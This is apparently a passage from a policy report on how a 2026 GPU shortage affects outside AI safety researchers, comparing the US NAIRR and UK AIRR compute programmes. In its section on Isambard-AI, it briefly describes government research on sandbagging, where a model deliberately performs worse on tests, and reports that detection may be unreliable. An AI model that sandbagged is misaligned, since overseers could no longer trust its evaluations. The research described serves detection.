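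| Kind of work | Half the GPUs at once | Half the GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting hosted models | No direct effect | No direct effect, but half the API budget means half the sample |
| Interpretability on small models | Little effect if one GPU is enough | Fewer models or repeat runs |
| Fine-tuning small models | About twice the time | Fewer combinations or repeat runs |
| Automated audits and jailbreak testing | About twice the time | An 80% chance of finding a rare behaviour falls to 55% |
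| Experiments on models of 70 billion parameters or more | The model may not fit | One run without repeats, or none |
| Training from scratch | From 170 days to 488 for a model of 6.9 billion parameters | Half as many models to compare |

Work near the top of the table degrades gradually as compute shrinks. Halving an evaluation's sample increases its margin of error by about 40%, which matters little if the difference between two models is large. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned each model on twelve combinations of subject and task, but they could have covered six and still learned something about how bad behaviour spreads.

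Research on large models can stop abruptly. A team that drops from two 80 GB GPUs to one can no longer load a 70-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision, so it must compress the model or choose a smaller one. *Consistency Training* ran each of its 70-billion-parameter configurations only once, so it had no repeat runs to cut.

Chip shortages limit training from scratch most because each model takes so many GPU hours. Tice and colleagues compared four versions of a model, which took about 80,000 GPU hours in total to train. With 40,000, they could have trained two, enough for one comparison. A group with a few thousand hours could not train one.

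A team doing fine-tuning or audits with half the GPU hours can often still publish a paper, but it will have fewer repeated runs and weaker tests. Readers may not know what the team would have done with more compute.

### Is compute the main limit?

There is good evidence that a lack of talent limits AI research more than a lack of compute does. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers before the 2026 shortage. More of them named talent than compute as an important factor in a project's success and as a limit on which projects they took on. But the survey covered AI research in general, and the heaviest users of compute were the most worried about getting enough of it.

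In late 2025, MATS Research, which trains people to enter AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones, even at organisations that had money to hire. MATS presents these accounts as impressions, and the interviews were about hiring, so staff naturally came up more than hardware.

Chen and colleagues' results are also evidence that compute is not the main limit. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by GPU capability had 84 to 90% of the total capability but only 27 to 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of just 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. Citations are a poor measure of whether research makes AI safer, but these results suggest that researchers with few chips can still do influential work.

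*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, depends on judgements that are hard to check. For example, researchers must decide what a good test result implies about a more capable model in real use. Several studies can also share the same mistaken assumption, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper is about AI agents that do research, but the point applies to human teams too. More GPUs let them run more experiments but don't make the results easier to interpret, so more experiments may not be enough.

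The case for compute starts with the experiments researchers could not run, and more than half of Lee and colleagues' survey respondents reported at least one that mattered to them. Surveys and published papers may also understate the problem, because researchers choose questions they can study with the hardware they have. Someone with four GPUs may never propose training a model from scratch, and so never reports dropping the idea for lack of compute.

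Khandelwal and colleagues describe how researchers first credited the success of CLIP, a model that links images and text, to its training objective. Controlled experiments later showed that the objective deserved less credit. Slocum and colleagues name both human effort and compute as bottlenecks in safety work.

Extra staff and chips can't make up for a company's refusal to give researchers access to its models. Slocum and colleagues could not consistently use the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models because safeguards against cyberattacks blocked the tests. Three outsiders studied the agents' behaviour in the real incident, working at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Researchers elsewhere could build an imitation of the incident, but more GPUs would not have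 given them the same access.

Compute is the main limit for only some outside researchers. Those who study small open-weight models can do a lot with four GPUs, and are more likely to lack experienced supervisors than compute. Research on closed models first requires the company's permission. Extra GPU hours most help teams that already have the people they need and want to train models, repeat experiments on large models, or search for rare behaviour.

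## The US National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the US government's main program for giving AI researchers outside industry access to computing. NSF, which funds much of the country's university research, leads it with other federal agencies. NAIRR has no supercomputer of its own. Researchers apply through a website for time on machines that federal agencies pay for, or for cloud computing, model access and software that companies donate.

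### From a task force to an operations centre

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NSF to set up a task force to plan the resource. The NAIRR Task Force's twelve members came from universities, government and private organisations. They began work in June 2021 and published *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* in 2023. In it, they proposed that several federal agencies pay for the machines and that an independent body run the website and help users. They named AI safety among the fields that would benefit.

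Congress has not passed a law to carry out the plan, so the scheme began on the president's authority. Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 gave NSF 90 days to start a pilot, which opened in January 2024 (NSF, 2024). Donald Trump later revoked the order, but an NSF spokesman told FedScoop that the pilot was still running. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a centre to run NAIRR, and NSF invited bids that September in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025).

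The pilot was due to end in January 2026. That month, NSF programme officer Apon (2026) declared it complete in *Resources and Funding Opportunites for Research and Education*, with more than 620 projects and 61 classrooms. But it kept running, and by September it had supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF.

On 1 September 2026, NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would run the new operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The two institutions will build a single national website, coordinate the suppliers of computing and support users. They will also set up a forum in which users elect a chair and a board. The centre will not add GPUs, because NSF does not let it spend the award on buying or running the machines that researchers use. NSF will review the centre's performance after two years and may renew the award for another five.

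### The money proposed and the money provided

The task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Most of it, $2.25 billion, was for computing, data and software. It proposed spending $750 million on new resources every two years and keeping each set for six years, so that some of the equipment would always be recent.

| Purpose | Proposed in 2023 | Provided |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, data and software | $375 million a year on average | $30 million from NSF by 2025, plus company contributions of about $80 million a year |
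| Running the scheme | $55–65 million a year | $7 million a year on average ($35 million over five years) |

The operations centre gets little more than a tenth of what the task force proposed for running the scheme. The comparison for computing is rougher. It uses figures for actual spending that UIDP, an organisation that connects universities with companies, published when the pilot had made about 340 awards. Even if NSF had spent its $30 million in a single year, that sum plus the company contributions would be less than a third of the annual amount in the plan.

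The $30 million probably leaves out most of the cost of the public supercomputers, since NSF built the pilot largely on machines it was already funding. The $80 million may overstate what companies spent, since it is the value of donated goods and services, and a company that counts its cloud time at list price reports more than the time costs to provide.

NSF would have struggled to pay for the task force's full plan from its existing budget. It spends about $700 million a year on AI researchers and research infrastructure, according to the Association of American Universities' *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026). The plan would have taken more than 60% of that.

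### The bill to make NAIRR permanent

The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law. Sponsors first introduced it in July 2023, and it has had bipartisan support since. The House version has passed the House Science Committee, according to the committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). Four senators reintroduced the Senate version on 29 April 2026. The Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026) lists safety and reliability among the bill's aims.

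When NSF announced the operations centre in September, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that the programme still had no permanent status. Legislation to make it permanent might not bring more computing. The House version of the bill relies on donations from federal agencies and industry instead of new appropriations, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. The bill would make NAIRR harder to abolish but leave it dependent on voluntary contributions.

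### Who can apply

US universities, nonprofits, government bodies and small companies with federal grants can apply. Graduate students can apply with a letter from their supervisor, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026). Granted sells grant-writing software, so it has an interest in making the scheme look attractive.

*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) explains that everyone on a project must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States and use an institutional email address. An independent researcher would therefore need a formal position with an eligible organisation before applying, and a co-author employed only by a British university could not use the award. Most machines are open to researchers without US citizenship.

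Projects must share their results openly, and NSF publishes the lead researcher's name and a summary of the project. Most academic safety work already meets these conditions. The conditions may be awkward for a team that wants to withhold some results, such as a new way to get around a model's refusals.

### How an application works

A group can ask for a small award to test its code or a larger one for a full study.

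| | Start-up award | Full research award |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Online form, with an optional page of text | Proposal of up to three pages |
| Length | Up to three months | Up to 12 months |
| Amount | Capped, on one machine or service | No set upper limit in 2024 |
| Decision | Within two weeks | Within three months |

A third kind, the "deep partnership", involves working closely with a company or a computing centre, which sets its own dates and terms.

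At least two reviewers read each proposal for a full award. They assess how well it fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether the method is feasible and whether the team is ready to start. They also check how the team calculated its request. Michael and Middelkoop warn that many applicants fail to connect the hours they request to the experiments they describe.

One request rated excellent shows what reviewers expect. The team had found that one training run took about 500 hours on an A100. It planned 200 runs, split between GPUs and another type of AI chip, and asked for 50,000 GPU hours and 25,000 hours on the other chips. An H100 was about twice as fast for this work, so the GPU request equals about 25,000 H100 hours. That would be enough to train one of the models that Tice and colleagues trained from scratch, but not all four that they compared.

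Applicants can also ask for model access instead of chips. Another sample request was for $16,000 for a year's use of an OpenAI model. Model access suits safety researchers who test models by prompting them.

A committee then matches successful proposals to resources. It includes people from every organisation that supplies computing or services, and it can reduce a request or move it to a different machine if the preferred one is full. Teams that request only publicly funded resources can keep their proposals hidden from the companies, which could matter to researchers who want to test a company's model for dangerous behaviour without the company knowing beforehand. If they ask that company to donate access, however, its representative can see the proposal.

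The promised wait for a decision has changed more than once. In May 2024, applicants who met the cut-off on the 15th were to hear by the end of the month, according to *NAIRR Program*, a page from ALCF, a national laboratory's computing centre. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* later gave three months, "due to the volume of requests being received", as did Michael and Middelkoop in September 2025. A year later, Granted reported that decisions came by the end of the following month, which would be a large improvement if it holds.

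On the slower schedule, a team that submits a full proposal on 16 January misses that month's cut-off, enters the February round and may not get a decision until mid-May. Setting up access takes another one to three weeks, so the first experiment could start in June, almost five months after the team applied. A start-up award is much faster and may be enough for a small interpretability study, although it is mainly meant to help teams prepare a larger request.

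An award doesn't guarantee that a machine will be available on a particular day. Gil and Jha report that AI researchers would need some guarantee of service before they could rely on national machines, especially near conference deadlines.

### Publicly funded machines

Michael and Middelkoop listed the machines available in September 2025. Together, the conventional GPU systems had 3,464 GPUs.

| GPU type | Number | Main locations |
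|---|---|---|
| H100 or Grace Hopper (a chip with an H100-class GPU) | 1,360 | Illinois, Texas, San Diego |
| A100 or A40 | 1,272 | Illinois, Indiana |
| V100 | 472 | Pittsburgh, San Diego |
| RTX 5000 | 360 | Texas |

About 39% of these GPUs were H100-class. Nearly a quarter were V100s or RTX 5000s, which date from 2017 and 2018. NAIRR also offered time on several machines with other kinds of AI chips, but researchers often have to adapt their software to use them.

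The H100-class GPUs could supply 11.9 million GPU hours a year if they ran continuously. The four-model comparison by Tice and colleagues would use about 0.7% of that. The total is small by commercial standards, since Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic leased in May 2026, has more than 60 times as many GPUs as all the machines in the table combined.

NAIRR users share some of these machines with users of ACCESS, the older NSF programme. A safety team can improve its chances of getting an award by applying to both programmes. But it may end up in the same queue either way, and a breakdown or funding cut at one centre would affect both programmes.

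NSF has since added newer hardware. According to Granted, selected teams can apply to partner with the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a new national centre led from Texas, and use thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 chips.

### What companies contribute

NSF counts more than 25 private partners, some of them nonprofits. In September 2025, applicants could request model access from OpenAI and Anthropic, and cloud computing from Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park. Other partners offered software or specialised chips.

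Voltage Park promised one million H100 hours, according to NSF, which is one of the few contributions with a published size. That equals about 114 H100s running for a year, or the compute needed to train 50 of Tice and colleagues' models. The amount is useful but finite, and company credits can also come with expiry dates and other conditions.

According to Granted, Nvidia offers dedicated access to at least four of its servers for at least a month. Each server has eight GPUs, so using four for a month comes to about 23,000 GPU hours. This suits a team training a model from scratch but is too much for a group that needs one GPU for a few weeks.

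Public funding obliges the computing centres to serve researchers for as long as their awards last. The companies appear free to reduce or stop their contributions, which NSF describes as in-kind. Michael and Middelkoop's September 2025 list puts the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds under "On Pause" without giving a reason. The pause came before the 2026 shortage, so rising GPU rents can't explain it, but it shows that three of the largest suppliers could stop taking requests while the scheme continued.

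### How much goes to safety research

According to Granted's copy of the NAIRR pilot's first call, the call emphasised "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI" and considered health, the environment and other subjects only secondarily. By May 2024, safety was one of several priorities. The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) lists "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" alongside cancer treatment, farming, manufacturing and climate.

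The wording changed again under the Trump administration, and the focus areas of September 2025 no longer mention safety by name. The closest one combines AI methods for scientific discovery with improvements in "AI interpretability, security and trust", a phrase that also appears among NSF's four goals for NAIRR as a whole. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, quotes the operations centre's deputy director as saying the centre is specifically aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to speed up science with AI.

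Part of the priority therefore survived the change of administration. Research on a model's internals fits an explicit goal of the scheme. Researchers who test whether models deceive their users have to present the work as research on trust or security, which they can usually do. Michael and Middelkoop list tests of existing models for "capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of a suitable project.

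No one appears to have published a count of the awards that went to safety research. NSF posts a summary of each project, so the awards could be counted, but the total would depend on how safety research is defined.

The projects that NSF publicises suggest that it doesn't promote NAIRR as a safety programme, but they can't show what share of the computing safety researchers receive. Apon's presentation describes five research projects in detail. Four apply AI to water systems, battlefield medicine, farm pests and Alzheimer's disease. The fifth detects faked audio and video, which concerns the misuse of AI rather than the unwanted behaviour of a model. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* also features the farm pest project. These examples aren't a random sample, and an agency that needs support from Congress has good reason to choose projects with obvious benefits.

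NSF also funds a service, separate from NAIRR, for studying the internals of large models.

### Requests and supply

There are no public figures for how many GPU hours researchers requested, how many they received or how many proposals failed. The longer wait is the best evidence that demand exceeded capacity, but the shortage could as easily have been in reviewers' time as in computing resources.

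Granted argues that NAIRR was held back by researchers' lack of a clear place to apply and someone to ask for help, and never by the number of GPUs. Gil and Jha partly support this, having found that many AI researchers didn't know about the national machines or thought learning to use them was too much work. But they also concluded that national investment in AI computing was insufficient. Both problems can exist together, and the access problem hides the shortage because researchers who never apply aren't counted as unmet demand. If the operations centre makes applying easier without adding machines, the queues could get longer.

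### The regional hubs

In August 2026, NSF announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs. Under the conditions in NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), universities submit a joint proposal, ideally with state governments, companies and charities. NSF expects to make about ten awards in each round, typically $4 million to $12 million over five years, with only one for each state or region. The first deadline was 4 November 2026.

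NSF's $100 million pays for coordination, for technical staff who keep the machines running and help researchers use them, and for training and course materials. None of it pays for computing, so the members must find all the funding for chips, storage, software and cloud services themselves. Khandelwal and colleagues put the 2024 price of a machine with four H100s at $130,000. At that price, $100 million would have bought about 3,000 H100s, more than double the number of H100-class GPUs on NAIRR's 2025 list. That calculation leaves out electricity, buildings and staff.

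The case for the programme is that a small federal grant can bring in much more from others. States and charities may buy hardware if NSF guarantees that skilled people will run it. Research groups also need staff, since their graduate students often end up maintaining the machines. Proposals must describe resources that will last the full five years, so a hub can't rely on a short-term gift.

During a shortage, hub members have to buy or rent in the same market as everyone else. A wealthy state that already owns a large machine can easily meet the programme's conditions, while a poorer one may struggle to apply at all. The programme could therefore widen the gap between regions, although NSF asks applicants to explain how they will serve smaller colleges.

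The hubs are for scientific discovery that uses AI, and safety is not one of their stated aims. A safety researcher at a member university could probably apply for time, but each hub will set its own rules. NSF encourages hubs with their own machines to join national sharing networks, which could let researchers elsewhere use idle capacity. One of these networks, the National Research Platform, already combines over 1,400 GPUs at 84 organisations, according to Apon.

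### Annual budgets, voluntary gifts and ageing machines

NAIRR depends on what Congress gives NSF each year. For 2026, the White House requested $3.9 billion for the agency. Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. For 2027, the White House again asked to cut NSF's budget by more than half. AAU notes that the request included substantial cuts even to programmes in AI, which the administration calls a priority.

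Supporters can point out that Congress rejected the first cut by a wide margin, that NAIRR has outlasted a change of president, and that the operations centre has a five-year award. But NSF's terms make continued funding depend on the agency's priorities, the centre's performance and the money available. Granted's claim that nobody has a reason to delay applying for fear that the scheme is temporary is therefore too strong. A researcher with a 12-month award runs little risk, but a university deciding whether to buy its own cluster can't assume that NAIRR will still be there in five years.

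Company contributions are also most at risk when researchers need them most, because a cloud company gives up more income for every hour it donates as GPU rents rise. A million H100 hours would have rented for $1.7 million at the one-year contract price in October 2025 and $2.35 million at the March 2026 price. Having many partners helps if one withdraws, and new companies have joined while others paused, but a shortage gives all the cloud companies the same reason to cut back at the same time. Donated model access may be safer, because token prices fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose.

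The public machines can't be withdrawn so easily, but they wear out. The task force's plan addressed this with a new round of purchases every two years. Without funding for those purchases, replacements depend on separate NSF awards, and neither the operations centre nor the hubs programme can use its federal funds to buy research machines.

Old GPUs are poorly suited to large open-weight models but still adequate for much safety research, such as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, which needed only four workstation cards from 2018. For larger experiments, supporters point to the new facility in Texas. Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas center, told Bruch that the facility would supply the computing NAIRR users need "for discovery at scale". Safety researchers will have to share it with other sciences, including particle physics experiments that Apon says have already used more than six million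 server-hours on an older Texas machine.

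## The UK AI Research Resource

Unlike NAIRR, the UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) has its own supercomputers. The government pays for two machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge, and researchers use them free of charge. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, runs most calls for applications with the government's science department. This was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) when AIRR opened in July 2025, but is the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) in newer documents.

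### The machines

Isambard-AI has 5,448 of Nvidia's H100-class GH200 chips, according to the government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. It has 1,362 servers with four chips each (University of Bristol, *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*). Even if each GPU had only the 80 GB of memory of a standard H100, one server could hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama model would need three.

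Isambard-AI's 5,448 Nvidia GPUs would yield 47.7 million GPU hours a year if they all ran continuously (5,448 × 8,760 hours), but maintenance and failed parts lower the real figure. Dawn's 1,024 Intel GPUs could yield at most 9 million. GPU hours on the two machines aren't interchangeable, because the chips differ in speed and code written for Nvidia GPUs often needs changes to run on Intel's.

The government has promised to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. Part of the increase was due by spring 2026 at Cambridge, where £36 million was to pay for a sixfold expansion with AMD's MI355X chips, according to DSIT's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026). The change history of the scheme's main web page, *AI Research Resource* (2025), shows that the government did not list AMD as a partner until 25 August, so the new chips may have arrived late.

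In *A decisive shift to power British AI* (2026), DSIT announced £750 million for a much larger national AI supercomputer. It is due to be deployed in 2030, so none of this money will relieve a shortage in 2026. Of the total, £400 million is for chips, including £150 million that the government has committed in advance to novel designs from start-ups and British firms.

Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world supercomputer rankings between November 2025 and November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). They dropped because other countries and companies kept building new machines.

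### What each route provides

AIRR had four main application routes in 2026. The table shows each award as the number of GPUs it would keep running continuously.

| Route | GPU hours | Time to use them | Equivalent in GPUs | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Up to 5 | No closing date |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Up to 9 | No closing date |
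| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 11 to 34 | Closed 16 January |
| AI open access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 6 to 320 | Closed 17 July |

Gateway awards are the smallest, but they are generous by the standards of most academic safety work. Khandelwal and colleagues' recipe for training a billion-parameter model from scratch takes 1,728 A100 hours, so a full Gateway award would cover it more than five times. The experiments in *Fail-Closed Alignment* took about 5,200 GPU hours in total, although on different chips. The three-month limit is probably a bigger obstacle than the number of hours, because a team needs its code and data ready at the start.

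Training larger models from scratch requires a larger award. A Gateway award would cover half the compute needed to train one of Tice and colleagues' models, which they trained on the same type of chip that Isambard-AI uses. An Innovator or open access award would cover their full comparison of four models.

The largest open access award is 1.4 million GPU hours, about 3% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. UKRI set aside up to 8 million hours for the whole call, or 17% of the yearly maximum. That would cover 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest.

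### How UKRI chose the largest projects

UKRI's open access call was quick, partly because applicants reviewed each other's proposals. The government published the call on 4 June 2026, applications closed on 17 July, and projects could start from 24 August, less than six weeks later. Under the rules in *AI open access call* (2026), each applicant had to assess up to five other proposals, and anyone who missed the reviewing deadline had their own proposal rejected. UKRI put applicants in separate pools so that nobody could improve their chances by marking a competitor down.

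Proposals fell into three tiers based on their reviews. UKRI gave priority to the top tier and used a partly random draw where needed, then did the same in the middle tier until the hours ran out. UKRI and BIST made the final decision.

A draw has some merit when reviewers can't reliably separate good proposals from slightly better ones. But a strong safety proposal could fail by chance, and the team would then have to wait for another call, which might not come. Review by applicants could also put safety researchers at a disadvantage if most of the pool works on proteins or fusion reactors, because few reviewers will know why a researcher would deliberately train a model to deceive.

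Applicants also had to show that they had used GPUs before and that more compute would advance their research. This favours groups that already have some hardware. A newer group could first use a Gateway award to collect this evidence.

### Where safety research fits

The open access call had six priority areas: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. An earlier call, which Startup Networks reposted, offered 200,000 to 1 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI and Dawn for the same kinds of science. Neither call listed AI safety or alignment, and reviewers for the open access call scored proposals on how well they matched its priorities.

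The heading that best suited safety groups was "AI for scientific discovery", which UKRI defined broadly enough to include new algorithms and software tools. UKRI took this wording from the Innovator route, which had no list of scientific fields, and moved it into the open access call after Innovator closed. A team with a new method for reading a model's internals could reasonably have applied under this heading, but a team that wanted to measure how often models lie would have had to explain what scientific discovery its work would accelerate.

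The first large call for Isambard-AI suited some safety work better. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) invited proposals in "fundamental AI research", particularly on robots and other embodied systems, and on defence and national security. But only universities and public research organisations could apply, and they had one week to do so.

| Applicant | Realistic routes in 2026 | Main obstacle |
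|---|---|---|
| University safety group | Gateway; Innovator until January; open access if the work fit a priority | No larger route open all year |
| Research charity | Gateway; open access if UKRI accepted the organisation | Limits on the type of research, and costs it had to cover |
| Safety start-up | Gateway, Rapid Access, open access, the cloud pilot, the Sovereign AI fund | The work had to lead to a product or fit a national priority |
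| Independent researcher | None alone | Needs a UK organisation |

The leader of an academic open access project also had to be a lecturer or equivalent, although UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* counted research software engineers and other technical professionals as academic staff. A PhD student would have needed a supervisor to lead the project.

UKRI allows only research organisations to use AIRR for fundamental research. A charity that does not qualify as a research organisation must describe its project as a feasibility study, industrial research or experimental development, and most work on model internals fits none of these categories.

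Subsidy rules limit the share of such a project's costs that free compute can cover. In the open access call, universities were exempt, but the limit for a small organisation was 70% of total costs for a feasibility study or industrial research and 45% for experimental development. If a small charity won the minimum 50,000 GPU hours and UKRI valued them at $2.35 each, the hourly price under a one-year H100 contract in March 2026, the compute would be worth $117,500. The charity would need to show at least $50,000 of other project costs and fund them itself, or about $144,000 for experimental development. Staff time could probably make up much of that, but a very small group might not have enough.

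Rapid Access supports AI products before they go on sale, and few safety charities are developing one. Its eligibility category, "micro, small and medium organisations", does appear to include charities.

This leaves a gap for mid-sized projects. A university group can get 10,000 GPU hours at almost any time of year, and UKRI assesses those requests promptly, according to Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. A group that needs 80,000 must wait for a call with a fixed deadline, and its subject may not qualify.

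### Safety projects on Isambard-AI

The government originally gave safety a more prominent place. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Schedule 1*, which contains the terms of Bristol's grant for Isambard-AI, lists AI safety research first among the machine's purposes, followed by research by universities, nonprofit research organisations and public bodies, including the government's Frontier Model Taskforce. That taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The terms also assume no commercial use of the machine.

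These terms date from before the taskforce changed its name, and the government may have amended them since. They show that the machine's intended users included safety researchers at nonprofits. They also allow both the university and the funder to approve users, so AISI's access doesn't have to go through the public calls.

AISI has used Isambard-AI since the earliest pilots and considers it a critical part of its research, according to the draft programme in the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026*. Its staff use the machine for work ranging from daily coding to large training and fine-tuning jobs. One AISI project tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse in a test than it could. One team hid the behaviour in models and another tried to find it. The researchers concluded that current methods may not detect sandbagging reliably,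 and that the more effective ones need deep access to the model, which outside evaluators often lack.

Yali Du of King's College London has used the machine to study groups of AI agents. Her team asks language models to write explicit strategies for social dilemmas, in which each agent can gain at the group's expense. Researchers can inspect these strategies before simulating hundreds of agents together. When the agents pursued individual gain, newer models sometimes produced worse results for the group than older ones.

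A university team can get time on the machine for safety work. AI security was one of the summit's seven main sessions, and AISI gave two of the three talks in that session. The programme doesn't show how computing time was divided, and some safety projects may have appeared under other headings or not at all.

Neither the government nor the Bristol centre appears to have published what share of Isambard-AI the AI Security Institute (AISI) gets. The share matters because the government can count AISI's hours as support for safety research even if outside researchers get very few. AISI does pass some resources on to them through its Alignment Project, which it says had £27 million in total funding by February 2026.

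### Start-ups on the same machine

Isambard-AI now also serves companies. Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund that invests in British start-ups, can award each of them up to 1 million GPU hours on the machine. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* lists the first six recipients, none of which it describes as a safety company. They include a company that builds coding assistants, one that makes AI tasks cheaper to run and one that designs microbes.

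Giving start-ups time on the machine is a large change, because its grant terms assumed no commercial use. The case for it is that start-ups struggled in the same rental market as academics, and that the government wants AI companies to stay in Britain. But it leaves fewer hours for researchers.

| Commitment or request | GPU hours | Share of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 open access call | 8 million | 17% |
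| Turing fellowships, average per year | 2 million | 4% |
| First six start-ups, at 1 million each | 6 million | 13% |
| Applications to Sovereign AI in three months | Over 67 million | Over 140% |

The first three rows total about a third of one year's maximum. However, projects can spread their hours over more than a year, and the fellows may use some of their hours on Dawn. AISI, the smaller routes and earlier awards share the rest of the maximum.

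TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* reports that more than 200 applicants requested the 67 million hours. The article is an opinion piece by an employee of io.net, a company that sells computing, and it gives no source for the number. Applicants also tend to request more of a free resource than they would buy. Even if they needed only half of what they requested, they would have used about 70% of the machine's capacity for a year.

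### Who can displace whom

Under AIRR's open access terms, UKRI and BIST may pause a project's access to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". They promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling, but set no minimum notice period and no limit on how long a pause can last.

UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* sets aside up to 6 million GPU hours over three years for a group of research fellows, or 500,000 for each fellow. All use of AIRR is subject to "scheduling prioritisation" in line with government objectives, and fellows who leave their hours unused for long periods may lose them to other research.

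The government has good reasons to keep these powers. A public health emergency might justify interrupting almost any other project, and idle awards waste scarce computing time. But nobody has defined a high priority project or ranked the users, so a safety team can't tell whether a start-up backed by Sovereign AI would come before it in the queue. AISI, as part of the government, seems better placed to have its work treated as urgent, so the same rule could help safety research inside government while delaying it at universities.

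Even a short pause can be hard for a large project to make up. A team with 1.4 million GPU hours to use in six months needs about 320 GPUs on average. If it loses one month, it needs 384 for the remaining five. UKRI also applies usage quotas over the life of each open access project to keep access predictable for everyone, and these could prevent the team from catching up. Catching up would be much easier for a small interpretability study that needs four GPUs.

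There are no published figures on how often UKRI has paused projects, or whose. It may have used the power rarely or never.

Even without priority in the queue, start-ups can still displace academics when the government decides how many hours to offer in each call. If Sovereign AI takes a larger share of Isambard-AI, UKRI has fewer hours to offer in the next open access round, although no researcher is told that their project has been paused.

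### The cloud pilot and Bede

In July 2026 the government tried renting capacity as well as building it. *Cloud access call* (2026) offered about 20 small and medium-sized firms up to £400,000 each in cloud credits, about £8 million in all. Applicants had one week to apply and had to be registered businesses, which excluded universities. The call did not mention charities, some of which are also registered companies.

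Reviewers scored each application on national benefit, impact, what difference the support would make, and whether the team could deliver. If demand far exceeded supply, they were to filter applications on national benefit and the team's ability to deliver, then draw lots for the 20 places. Eligible firms that lost the ballot would go on a reserve list for any later round.

The government presented the credit scheme as a pilot, so it could later be extended to researchers. The credits could give them access to cloud providers' chips that AIRR lacks. But unlike an award of GPU hours, the credits would buy less computing time as GPU rental prices rose.

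Regional machines are another alternative for university researchers, but they can close to outsiders. Bede, the northern English supercomputer, closed to them when its grant ended in July 2026. Each of the six remaining members now gets a sixth of the machine instead of an eighth, or a third more time for its own staff, according to the University of Manchester. Manchester also recommends Bede for testing whether code will scale up to AIRR. Researchers elsewhere can no longer use Bede for this and would have to run such tests on a Gateway award.

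### What the evaluation found

The consultancy London Economics evaluated AIRR's set-up and early operation, partly by surveying its users, and BIST published the evaluation in November 2026. Salmon reports that London Economics counted 414 projects at 43 UK universities, an average of just under ten each, which made universities the heaviest users.

London Economics evaluated AIRR very favourably and called the speed of its set-up "remarkable" compared with the years that government infrastructure usually takes. The vast majority of surveyed users thought the benefits outweighed the time and effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services.

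The consultants also found that capacity had met demand during the period they studied. But they saw early signs that it was beginning to limit use, and linked these in particular to the new allocations through Sovereign AI.

This is the best available evidence on whether AIRR has been large enough, but a survey of users leaves out people who were refused and those who never applied because their subject wasn't on the list. Capacity can therefore look sufficient because approved projects got enough, even if other researchers went without. The government also controls part of the demand through its calls. If it offers 8 million hours for fusion and materials science, an outside safety group that needed 80,000 for alignment research may not appear in the figures.

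The evaluation is also limited because it covers only the first phase of operation, before the start-up awards had their full effect. Demand has probably grown since, as rising GPU rental prices in 2026 also gave academics and companies more reason to apply for free hours.

A companion report estimated that the UK's public spending on AI compute returns about £6 for every £1. The estimate covers more than AIRR, and an economic return is a poor measure of safety research, whose main benefit may be preventing accidents. If ministers judge the scheme mainly on such returns, start-ups will find it easier than safety groups to justify their computing time.

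### A demand estimate that does not add up

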